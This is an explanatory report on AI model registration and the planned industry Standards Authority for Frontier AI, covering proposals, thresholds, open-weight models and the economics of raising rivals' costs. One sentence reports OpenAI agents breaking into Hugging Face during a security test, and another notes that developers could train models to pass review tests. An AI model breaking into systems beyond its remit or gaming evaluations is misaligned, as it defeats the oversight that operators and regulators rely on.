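# Whether industry-run registration of AI models would keep out smaller developers

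## What registration of AI models means and who might run it

Registration of AI models requires a developer to enter itself or its models in a register and supply specified information. Academics have proposed government registers since 2023. In 2026 the largest developers started planning a body of their own. OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on one, according to The Straits Times in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported plans to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already proposed in July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, that the most capable models should eventually have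 to pass a standards body's assessment before release in the United States. No industry-run register of AI models was operating in early December 2026, so most of the evidence on whether one would shut out smaller developers has to come from other industries, such as stockbroking and telephone equipment, and applies to AI only by analogy.

### From a list to a gate

Under plain registration, a developer files its information and carries on, while licensing forbids an activity until an authority has approved it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford essay by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues on which AI rules are workable, compares registration to ticking a box and contrasts it with the review and deliberation involved in licensing. The essay also acknowledges that the distinction can blur. An American pesticide maker "registers" its product with the Environmental Protection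 Agency, but the registration is effectively a license because the agency weighs the costs and benefits of using the product and can refuse.

A register turns into a license in three steps. First, someone sets up the register and developers file entries. Then the operator gains the power to refuse or cancel entries. Finally, the companies a developer depends on (cloud hosts, app stores, business customers) deal only in registered models. The register works as a license only if both of the later steps happen. A firm that is refused loses only the right to call its model registered if customers will still buy from unregistered firms. If customers must check the register but the operator has to accept every complete filing, developers face some paperwork and perhaps some delay.

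The third step gives registration most of its force. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or to use its services. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, would require businesses to verify that their models are registered, much as US employers verify that a new hire may legally work, and would fine large organizations a share of annual turnover if they did not. One practical reason to put this duty on buyers is that agencies often fail to police registers themselves, and buyers who risk a fine are harder for developers to ignore. Guha and colleagues cite a sample of US clinical trials in which almost 55 percent broke the rules on reporting results to a federal database, while officials avoided punishing anyone.

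Hadfield (2026) writes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that registration becomes, "as a practical matter", a condition of market access, and that suspending a model's registration can halt the model quickly. She also raises the possibility of software that checks a model's registration status every time a customer's program calls the model.

Registration doesn't strictly require a statute. A cloud company or an app store could use its contracts to allow only registered models. Google, one of the three companies planning the new body, owns both a cloud business and an app store.

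Hadfield's scheme stops short of licensing because it sets no standard for a model to meet. A developer discloses information, and the operator has few grounds to refuse registration beyond an incomplete or dishonest filing, although the off-switch leaves room for judgments about danger. Hassabis's plan would be milder at first, with laboratories sharing models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved effective, models would have to pass it to enter the US market, which would amount to licensing.

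### What registration is for

The stated aim of the 2023 and 2024 proposals was to inform governments, not to protect big companies. Only people inside a handful of companies knew how large the newest models were, what data they were trained on or how they had been tested, and governments knew only what the companies chose to tell them. Hadfield, who had been an independent policy adviser to OpenAI since 2018, and her two co-authors wanted developers of models slightly beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, to register confidentially with a secure government office, perhaps in the Commerce Department. In the same month, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, listed registration and reporting as one of three building blocks for regulating the most capable models, alongside a process for setting standards.

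The first purpose of registration was visibility. Another was safety, since an official who learns from one developer's filing that a new kind of model can help with weapons knows to check other developers' models. Registration also supports accountability by recording a name and address, so that a regulator or someone with a legal claim can find out who is responsible for a model, just as company registration tells a claimant where to send legal papers.

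Critics suspect that the light version of registration is meant to prepare for the heavy one. McKernon and colleagues deny that their register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and they recommend against attaching licenses or mandatory standards to it. But they also list licensing systems, tiered access controls and compulsory off-switches among the things a register could later make possible. Both statements can be sincere, but the list is still relevant to a small developer judging the proposal.

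### Who keeps the register

Most of the academic proposals were for a register run by a government agency. Such an agency can fine a developer or forbid a release, and a firm it refuses can generally ask a court to review the decision. McKernon and colleagues want government to run the register with as little outsourcing as possible, partly to build expertise and partly because delegation has gone badly elsewhere. They cite credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft. Both cases involved too much leniency towards established firms, so they are little evidence of whether delegation would exclude newcomers.

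A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government agency that can approve, change or reverse what it does. The most often cited example is FINRA, which *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) describes as the industry-funded organization that oversees stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Where the law requires an SRO's approval to do business, a firm that is refused is shut out of the market, just as it would be if a government agency refused it. The firm can appeal to the supervising agency, but the appeal protects it only to the extent that the agency is willing to overrule the industry.

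The plan reported in September is for a private body with no supervisor. Such a body has no legal power over anyone who has not joined, but it can withhold membership or a certificate. Whether that hurts a developer depends on whether hosts, insurers and customers insist on the certificate. If they do, a firm that is refused one loses its market and has no agency to appeal to, so it must persuade a court that the refusal broke a contract or the antitrust laws. Stan notes that the planned body's enforcement powers have not been set out, so nobody can yet say how far it would go.

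Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the companies' leaders initially wanted different arrangements. In July, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases from the day it opened, Hassabis wanted the supervised industry body, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted a US-led international forum. The article also notes that all three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification requires, and that startups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

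### What a developer would have to supply

How high a barrier registration would be for smaller developers depends on its requirements, and published proposals vary widely. The list from McKernon and colleagues asks for little more than filling out a form. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which proposes an industry-funded regulator under federal oversight, describes requirements that would take something closer to a compliance department to meet.

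To identify developers, McKernon and colleagues ask for a legal name, a registration or tax number, an address and an emergency contact, which a company can provide with very little work. But they also require the developer to be a legally recognizable entity, so a loose group of volunteers who train a model together would have to form one first.

Training scale means the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the amounts of data and computing used. Computing is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, added up over the whole training run. The proposal allows errors of 10 percent on computing and parameters and 5 percent on data. A developer can calculate its computing from its hardware and how long the hardware ran, which takes an engineer's time but no extra computing. A company that builds on someone else's model may have more trouble, because its records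 don't include the figures for the original.

Safety testing can sharply increase the cost of registration. McKernon and colleagues ask only for the methods and results of tests the developer has already run. Google proposes that, before releasing a materially new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), a developer attest that it followed its own published safety framework and tested to appropriate standards. Serious testing requires computing power to run the model through large numbers of tasks, and specialists in fields such as biology and computer intrusion. Having few customers doesn't reduce either need. A thirty-day outside review would also delay release, which is an irritation for a company with other models on sale but would leave a startup with one product paying a month of salaries with nothing new to sell.

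Incident reporting requires someone to monitor for incidents. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers state which safety indicators they monitor, what level triggers a response and when they would notify the authorities. Employing staff to do the monitoring costs more than writing the statement.

Audits are the most burdensome item on Google's list. Each year an outside firm would check whether the developer had followed its framework, which must cover risk thresholds, the security of unreleased models, incident response and internal governance. Later audits would examine the models themselves. Google says most frontier laboratories already have such frameworks, so their main new expense would be the auditor. A newcomer would also have to write a framework and hire people to carry it out.

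Developers would also have to keep their registrations up to date. McKernon and colleagues propose two updates a year, because they judged the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department was considering in 2024 too burdensome. They would require a full new filing only when a version exceeds its predecessors by about 20 percent in size, computing or data.

### Which smaller developers, and above what line

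None of this applies to a developer below the threshold, the level of size, revenue, computing power or capability above which registration becomes compulsory. Defenders of the industry plans rely heavily on this exemption. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that non-frontier models from startups or universities would not be expected to take part in Hassabis's scheme.

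The exemption for smaller developers may not last. McKernon and colleagues suggest 10^26 FLOP of training as one trigger for registration, and Google accepts that figure as a placeholder until there is a test of capability. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been halving every eight or nine months. At that rate, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP takes a tenth as much after 27 to 30 months. A fixed FLOP threshold would therefore exempt increasingly capable models, which will prompt calls to lower it. A fixed capability threshold would cover smaller developers as their models reach it. Only a threshold that rises with the leading models would keep small firms exempt permanently, but it would stop covering dangerous abilities once they became common.

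"Smaller developer" here means one far below the leading companies in revenue and staff, and the term covers at least four kinds, with different exposure:

- A startup training its own models is the likeliest to cross the line, and wants to. It bears the full list of duties with a small staff and usually a single product.
- An open-weight developer publishes its trained parameters, the weights, for anyone to download and run. It can file as easily as anyone. What it cannot do is monitor or withdraw the model afterwards.
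- A company adapting others' models does little training itself, so it may never have to register anything. It does have to check that the model underneath is registered, and it loses its product if that entry is suspended. Further training can also raise a model's abilities, as Guha and colleagues point out, so an adapted model might need an entry of its own.
- An academic group has no sales from which to pay for compliance. General thresholds will seldom reach it, but McKernon and colleagues would set a second trigger at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the main one, for models trained mainly on sensitive material such as biological sequences or cybersecurity. A university laboratory or a small biotechnology firm could meet that.

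Guha and colleagues argue that registration could also harm the public. Much of what outsiders know about large models comes from researchers and open-source developers, so a register that burdens them could leave regulators knowing less. They give no measurements to support this argument, which is strongest if the threshold for registration is low.

### Open-weight models

Registration assumes that someone controls the product. The developer of a closed model does, because every user reaches the model through the developer's own service, and the developer can fix it or switch it off. Once a developer has published a model's weights, copies sit on thousands of machines, and some of their owners retrain them, rename them and pass them on. If the register's operator then suspends the original entry, the copies still work. McKernon and colleagues conclude that governments should check open models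 before release, and to a higher standard than closed ones. They expect heavier rules for open models in many places, but acknowledge that the European Union's AI Act leans the other way and that experts disagree.

It is unclear who should register a copy of a model. The original developer may not know that the copy exists, and the person who modified it may be a student with no company. A website that hosts models for download could be made responsible, but Guha and colleagues found more than 120,000 models on the largest such site, Hugging Face, in 2023, and registering even a small share of them could overwhelm a regulator. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model and runs it only for its own purposes should have to check the register. She could treat the matter as minor because she considered open-weight models too small to count as frontier models, which is no longer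 a safe assumption.

The duty would probably fall on cloud hosts and commercial users, because they are the easiest to find, so the burden would reach companies below the registration threshold. Hassabis's rules would cover every frontier-class model whatever its country of origin, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). If a foreign laboratory published a strong model and saw no reason to submit it to an American body, it would lose little, since it was giving the model away. But an American startup that had built its product on that model would have to find another supplier, even though the startup was too small to have to register. The registered alternatives may well belong to the companies that set up the register.

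## The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

For most of the summer of 2026, the leaders of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for some form of government involvement. They settled on the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which has no government supervision, only after the White House failed to agree on a supervised version. This history is relevant to their motives, and it explains why so much about SAFA is still undecided.

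### From the June order to SAFA

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to their strongest models before release. But within weeks an export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them. Axios reports that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return, with no established rules to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, limited GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted, and released it publicly only after testing and talks with the Commerce Department.

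Both companies thought the government had overreacted, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. They wanted rules they could plan around. A startup would want that too, perhaps more, because Anthropic was able to spend two and a half weeks negotiating in Washington and a company with thirty employees probably couldn't. So the demand for a standing body isn't in itself a sign that the large companies were trying to shut anyone out.

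In a white paper published the same month, Google proposed the Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO), an industry-funded regulator governed jointly by independent and industry representatives. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, explains that FARO would set safety standards, review companies' procedures, oversee audits before release and pay well enough to attract specialists. Google also suggests that other countries could accept a FARO approval without repeating the evaluation. A small developer could then enter many markets with one approval, which would save a firm with no offices abroad a lot of duplicated work, but a single refusal would shut it out of all those markets.

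Gondwe's main criticism is that the plan treats frontier threats as exceptional and leaves most other harms to existing law, which lets Google help define what counts as an AI problem. He also warns that FARO's independence from its funders would need protection, especially because Google wants the regulator to weigh "speed to market in a global race." A new company with one product would also benefit from a quick regulator, as long as it was quick with companies its reviewers did not know.

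Demis Hassabis published his essay on July 14, after months of briefing the administration, rival laboratories and European officials. He wanted the body running before the end of the year. Its board would be mostly independent and would include experts such as winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Kahn (2026) adds in *A FINRA for AI?* that the body would design the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier. It would also encourage developers to publish system cards (documents describing a model's abilities and test results), follow strong security practices and pay for safety research.

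Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the essay. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who had generally opposed anything like licensing, thought its proposal was better than direct government regulation. Kahn's list of supporters includes no small model developer. That is weak evidence, since reporters quote famous people, but the early support did come from companies that build or buy the largest models.

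By July 20 the administration had its own plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), much as FINRA does. Kahn notes that no federal agency except the SEC has a law expressly allowing it to hand powers to self-regulatory organizations and supervise them. Under the proposal, Wall Street firms worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks would help set the safety standards. That detail probably matters more to smaller developers than the choice of agency, because banks buy a lot of software and would have good reason to require their suppliers to meet a standard they had helped write.

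When the story appeared, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the proposal and Trump had not yet seen it. The tests, the funding and the SEC's precise role were unclear.

The White House drafted an executive order to create a body that government and industry would run together, but the effort stalled. Stan reports that the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by the news site The Information, attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both explanations can be true. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further. If that account is right, SAFA has no supervisor partly because the government declined to be one, and partly because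 two very large companies outside SAFA objected to any supervisor.

The plan became more urgent in September. OpenAI agents had broken into the model-hosting site Hugging Face during a security test, and on September 12 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described how far the plan had advanced. As of December 5, there was no public sign that the authority had launched.

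### What SAFA would do

SAFA would mainly write standards, which would be voluntary, according to *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* in Hong Kong's 信報. The central standards would support outside testing of models before release, and others would cover how developers report safety and security incidents. SAFA would also spell out what the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises require in practice. For example, it would tell a developer that had promised to check its models for dangerous abilities which checks to run and how thoroughly.

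SAFA would also set the qualifications for independent auditors, which could affect smaller developers more than the tests do. If customers or regulators come to accept only audits by qualified firms, SAFA's criteria will determine how many such firms there are, and therefore how long new clients wait and how much they pay. Large laboratories can keep an auditor on retainer, but startups would have to wait for one.

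The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of that work, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up. Recent turnover at CAISI gives their doubts some support. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. Some members want SAFA to add its own tests to CAISI's, but how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work is unsettled.

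Who runs the tests matters to a small company largely because it affects who pays for them. If SAFA did the testing with its founders' money, a startup could get an expensive evaluation at little cost to itself. If the developer had to hire an outside tester, its bill would not be lower just because its sales were. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the funding for his version because the body would need "world-class technical talent" and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times. An industry levy could still burden small members if everyone paid the same amount, but it could be light for them if it were based on revenue.

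The group was also discussing names for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. 李 lists these:

- Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI policy until June 2026 and before that a partner at the venture capital firm a16z
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture investor
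- Beth Barnes, founder of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as a possible scientific adviser
- Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, also as a possible scientific adviser

Some of the six candidates had not yet heard from the group, though 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had already approached Krishnan about the top job. Two of the candidates have a background in venture capital, which profits when startups succeed, so the list doesn't appear hostile to newcomers. But none of the six runs a small company that builds models.

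Meta and many open-source developers would probably stay out of the first round of assessments, so it would mainly assess the founders. This is evidence against the idea that the founders designed SAFA to burden rivals immediately, but it would also let them fit the tests to their own companies' practices before anyone else had to take them. The others could come under SAFA's standards later if their models reached the relevant level of capability, as judged by benchmarks that SAFA would write.

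The founders have not decided who can join SAFA, who votes, or what happens to a member that ignores the rules. Smaller developers therefore can't tell whether they could join, would have to follow the rules without being members, or would be unaffected.

### How SAFA could work as a register

The companies call SAFA a standards body, and the reported plan doesn't include registration. But several of SAFA's functions would produce a register as a by-product.

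To decide which models count as frontier, SAFA has to know which models exist and how capable they are. A developer near the threshold would have to identify its model and hand over test results, or SAFA would have to collect this information itself. Either way, SAFA ends up with a list of developers and models, sorted by whether the standards apply. Incident reporting would keep the list current, because a report is of little use unless SAFA knows whose model was involved, which version it was and whom to contact.

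The tests and audits could give SAFA the power to refuse models, depending largely on whether it sets a pass mark. No model can fail a standard that only requires developers to run tests and publish the results. But if a standard sets a maximum acceptable level of risk, SAFA would in practice be refusing to register any model that exceeds it.

SAFA can't by itself create a market where buyers reject unlisted models. Google's cloud business could provide part of one, and all three companies sell to large firms whose purchasing departments like to have a certificate on file.

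SAFA might also hurt the developers it exempts from testing. Hassabis told Axios that the frontier label would be a "prestige kind of asset," since being tested shows that a model matters. If he is right, exempt developers would lack that asset. For example, if a hospital's purchasing office asked every supplier for its SAFA results, a startup whose model was too small to need testing would save the cost of the tests but might lose the contract. Letting any developer volunteer for a cheaper test would largely solve this, provided SAFA had the staff to run it.

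An exemption from the first round has a similar drawback for open-weight developers and Meta. They would avoid the early costs but might miss the period in which SAFA's members write the tests, reporting forms and qualification requirements for auditors. When their models crossed the threshold, they would have to meet standards that other companies had already built their procedures around.

### The complaint that it would exclude

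The most concrete evidence of exclusion so far comes from the government's own review scheme. Officials finished the framework for reviews under the June order by August 1 and previewed it to selected technology companies, but didn't publish it. Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that the previews generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September more than 25 organizations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to release the framework. The coalition argues that the secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories and leaves everyone else unable to see the rules.

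The framework is voluntary, and a startup far below the frontier may never need it. But a developer that knows what reviewers look for can prepare months earlier than one that doesn't, and the favored companies get this advantage without spending anything. The risk that a developer could train a model to pass the tests is a decent argument for withholding the questions from everyone, but it doesn't justify showing the procedure to only a few companies.

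SAFA could unintentionally repeat the pattern, because its founders would know the standards from having written them. On September 13, Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, a Canadian company that trains its own models, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and who would get to take part. Gomez has a commercial reason to say this because Cohere competes with the three companies, and it is also the kind of company that the rules might start to cover as it grows.

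Open-weight developers have the most to fear from being absent when SAFA sets its standards. 李 reports a concern that SAFA would become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers in particular would struggle to help set its standards. Hassabis thinks that within 18 months open models could have today's worrying cyber abilities and much graver biological and nuclear ones, and he wants the rules of his proposed body to cover both open and closed models. Although open developers are absent from the first round, a benchmark that tracked those dangers would apply to them soon after it applied to the founders.

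Meta and Nvidia had more influence on events than any of these critics, but their opposition is weak evidence of how small developers would fare. Meta is among the largest companies in the world. Nvidia sells chips to developers of every size and would lose customers if rules reduced their number, so its interests are closer to those of startups. But Huang's recorded objection was to the warnings about AI. On September 14 he called them "irresponsible" and said that predictions of humanity's destruction had no basis in science, which is an argument against any regulation. Zuckerberg and Huang may have made things worse for smaller firms, because the supervised body they opposed would probably have given a company it refused somewhere to appeal, and SAFA as planned would not.

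The defenders' best reply is still the exemption for startups and university models below the frontier. How long it protects them depends on whether the threshold rises as the leading models improve. Hassabis wants the benchmarks updated regularly as capabilities evolve, which could mean raising the threshold or only adding new dangerous abilities to an otherwise fixed list. SAFA would make that choice, and its founders have an interest in the outcome.

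Another reply is that the leading laboratories know things nobody else does. Gondwe, though critical of Google's plan, accepts that regulators can't oversee a technology they don't understand, and the turnover at CAISI makes it hard to argue that the government could do the job itself. This is a good reason for the laboratories to help design the tests, but a much weaker one for letting them decide who belongs, who pays and where the threshold is set. Some of the expertise is also outside the laboratories. Barnes, for example, is on the list of possible scientific advisers.

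The strongest protection for smaller developers was in Hassabis's own design, which called for a board with an independent majority and seats for open-source developers, and for federal oversight of the whole body. SAFA has reportedly dropped the federal oversight. For smaller developers, the most important unknown is probably whether it keeps the board rules.

Many public critics worry instead that such a body would be too lenient. Kahn quotes Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who says "self-regulation is not viable," and points to a long run of complaints that FINRA goes easy on big brokerages. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, asked for a clear path from voluntary to mandatory testing and for independent audits of compliance. But a body that is lenient with its founders may still be strict with other developers, and mandatory testing would make that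 strictness matter more to new entrants.

### The White House accord and its deadline

On September 29, five days after the SAFA report, the White House also took up self-regulation, with a wider group of companies. Trump hosted the heads of the main American AI companies and published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence." *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here means ordinary AI. It is Trump's preferred substitute for "Artificial Intelligence," a term he signed an order to replace the same day (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

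Other accounts describe a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported it on September 30 as the product of the same meeting, with the same six signers, so the two names almost certainly refer to one document. It can look like a separate October agreement because some commentary came later. For instance, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, wrote on October 13 that it charts a path toward self-regulation. Londono welcomed it but noted that other questions remained unanswered.

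The signers promised to set up internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the staff who oversee those controls enough authority. They also agreed to independent audits and to a board-level committee that would review progress reports. The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding," and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the message as "police yourselves." Zuckerberg, who had opposed a new regulator, presented the agreement as a start.

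In early October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent would also serve on it, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Clayton and Bessent would both know how to revive the idea of a body reporting to the SEC.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the force has since set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external auditors for the promised safety audits.

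No small developer signed the accord, so none has to meet that deadline. The accord is more likely to affect them indirectly. Six of the industry's most powerful companies will soon be able to tell customers that an outside firm audits their safety, and customers may start to expect the same of every developer. SAFA plans to set qualifications for auditors, and if it launches on schedule, it could be doing so just as customers begin to ask for audits. Nothing public formally links the two efforts, but SAFA's three founders are among the accord's six signers.

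### Amodei's alternative

Amodei had asked for something much tougher. His model for an agency that could block releases is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

Amodei's agency would be the greater barrier for a startup at the frontier, because a refusal would immediately have the force of law and no customer could ignore it. But federal agencies normally have to explain their decisions and defend them in court, and their officials don't sell competing models. SAFA's founders do. It would start with no legal power, but it could still close off much of the market through other companies' purchasing rules. A small developer could reasonably prefer either one, depending on whether it worried more about strictness or about rivals' influence.

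Anthropic is nevertheless helping to build SAFA. Its co-founder Jack Clark called Hassabis's framework "excellent," and according to Axios, he expects outside testing to produce standards that would "feed into policy." On that view, SAFA would come before the agency.

Members of Congress have begun drafting laws for the later stage. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act amounts to full licensing, requiring approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

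SAFA's early choices could outlast it under any of these proposals. MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on independent verification organizations, the kind of firm SAFA plans to qualify. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it quickly, the three companies would have had well over a year to establish how developers test frontier models. A federal evaluator would then find it easier to adopt their method than to invent another.

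## How a registration rule can raise a rival's costs

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Companies usually resist rules that cost them money, so people may take a large developer's request for regulation as a sign of good faith. It may well be one, but the developer may also stand to profit from the rule. Economists developed the theory for coal mines, oil companies and drug makers, and most of the reasoning carries over to a register of AI models.

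### A wage agreement in the coalfields

In 1950 the United Mine Workers, the American coal miners' union, reached a national wage agreement. The trustees of the union's welfare fund later sued the partners in one coal company for royalties under the agreement. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the partners replied that the agreement was part of a conspiracy between the union and the large operators to end overproduction by eliminating smaller companies. They alleged that the main method was to impose the same terms on every company, whether or not it could pay.

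The large companies would have to pay the higher wages too. An earlier appeals court decision, *Pennington v. United Mine Workers of America*, describes the alleged deal that led them to accept this. They agreed not to protest wage increases that they could match with higher productivity, and the union agreed to help finance the machines. The union also promised not to make special agreements with small operators in Kentucky and Tennessee.

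*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) summarizes a 1968 analysis by the economist Oliver Williamson, in which an industry-wide wage raised costs more for small firms, which relied on labor, than for dominant firms, which relied on machinery. For example, if a small mine needs two hours of labor for a ton of coal and a large, mechanized mine needs half an hour, a wage increase of $1 an hour adds $2 a ton to the small mine's costs and 50 cents to the large one's. If the price of coal then rises by $1 a ton, the large mine gains 50 cents a ton and the small one loses $1.

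The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts, holding that a union loses its exemption from the antitrust laws if it agrees with one group of employers to impose a wage scale on others. It also held that companies may jointly lobby officials even when they intend to eliminate competition. So the coal operators could lawfully ask the government for a minimum wage that would ruin small mines, but they risked antitrust liability if they arranged one privately with the union. An AI standards body without government supervision would be closer to the private arrangement.

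### When a rule pays

Salop and Scheffman turned this idea into a formal model. One dominant firm faces many small rivals, each too small to affect the market price. The dominant firm can choose how strict a rule is, and a stricter rule raises everyone's costs. Its profit is the price minus its average cost, multiplied by the quantity it sells. If it keeps its output unchanged, the rule therefore pays when

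Δp > ΔAC

Here Δp is the increase in the price at which the firm can sell the same quantity as before, and ΔAC is the increase in its own average cost.

The price increase depends mainly on the rivals' marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit. In the model it works out as

Δp = ΔMC ÷ [1 + d ÷ ((1 − s) × r)]

where ΔMC is the rise in the rivals' marginal cost, s is the dominant firm's market share, and d and r are elasticities, which measure how strongly buyers cut their purchases and rivals expand their sales when the price rises by 1 percent. Take a dominant firm with half the market, d = 1 and r = 2. The bracket equals 2, so a rule that adds $5 to the rivals' marginal cost raises the price by $2.50, and the dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than that. When buyers can easily do without the product, d is large and the price hardly moves. When rivals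 can supply any amount at a constant cost, the price rises by the full $5.

Suppose buyers want 100 − p units at price p. The incumbent's cost is 20 per unit, and rivals can supply any amount at 40. With no rivals the incumbent would charge 60, but at any price above 40 the rivals would take its customers. It therefore charges 40 (strictly, slightly less), sells 60 units and earns 1,200. If a registration rule then adds 5 to the rivals' unit cost, the incumbent can charge 45. Whether its profit rises depends on how much the rule adds to its own cost.

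| Added to rivals' unit cost | Added to incumbent's unit cost | Price | Units sold | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 2 | 45 | 55 | 1,265 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 45 | 55 | about 1,200 |
| 5 | 4 | 45 | 55 | 1,155 |

The incumbent would support the rule if it added 2 to its own cost and oppose it if it added 4. The break-even is about 3.2, less than the price increase of 5, because the incumbent serves the whole market and loses five sales when the price goes up. With an added cost of 4, it earns 1 more on each of the remaining 55 units but gives up a profit of 20 on each of the five lost sales, so its total profit falls by 45.

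The simple condition is exact if the incumbent's sales don't change. Suppose it can make only 50 units, so rivals sell the other 10. Without the rule, it earns 1,000. With the rule, the price rises by 5 and its cost per unit rises by 4, so it still sells 50 units and earns 1,050. It would support any rule that raised its cost per unit by less than the 5 it gains in price. An AI developer that lacked the computing power to serve every customer would be in a similar position.

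Buyers lose in either case. Under the rule that adds 5 to rivals' unit costs and 2 to the incumbent's, buyers pay 275 more for the 55 units they still buy, and those who stop buying lose another 12.50 in benefit. The incumbent gains only 65 of this. The other 222.50 is compliance costs and value lost from sales that no longer happen. The rivals' readiness to enter had kept the price at 40, but they weren't selling anything before the rule, so they lose nothing and an investigator would find no bankrupt competitors.

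Harm to a competitor isn't the same as harm to competition, and Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, propose testing for both. They ask whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs, and then whether this lets the excluding firm raise its price above the competitive level. A register could easily meet the first test but not the second. If it shut out ten American startups while customers could still turn to cheap foreign models, the startups would be gone, but prices would stay low and the incumbents would have gained little.

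### Why this beats cutting prices

Predatory pricing is the better-known way to drive out a competitor. A firm sells very cheaply until the competitor leaves, then raises prices to recover its losses. The firm usually loses more than the competitor in the meantime because it sells more, and it may not recover those losses if new competitors enter when prices rise.

In the example, the incumbent could cut its price to 35 to discourage its rivals. It would sell 65 units and earn 975, giving up 225 in every period. The rivals could return as soon as the price rose above 40, so the incumbent would gain nothing from the lost profit. Scheffman and Higgins make the same point in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs* about any market with many rivals that can expand easily. They argue that price cuts can't work there unless something stops competitors from coming back, but that raising rivals' costs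 can.

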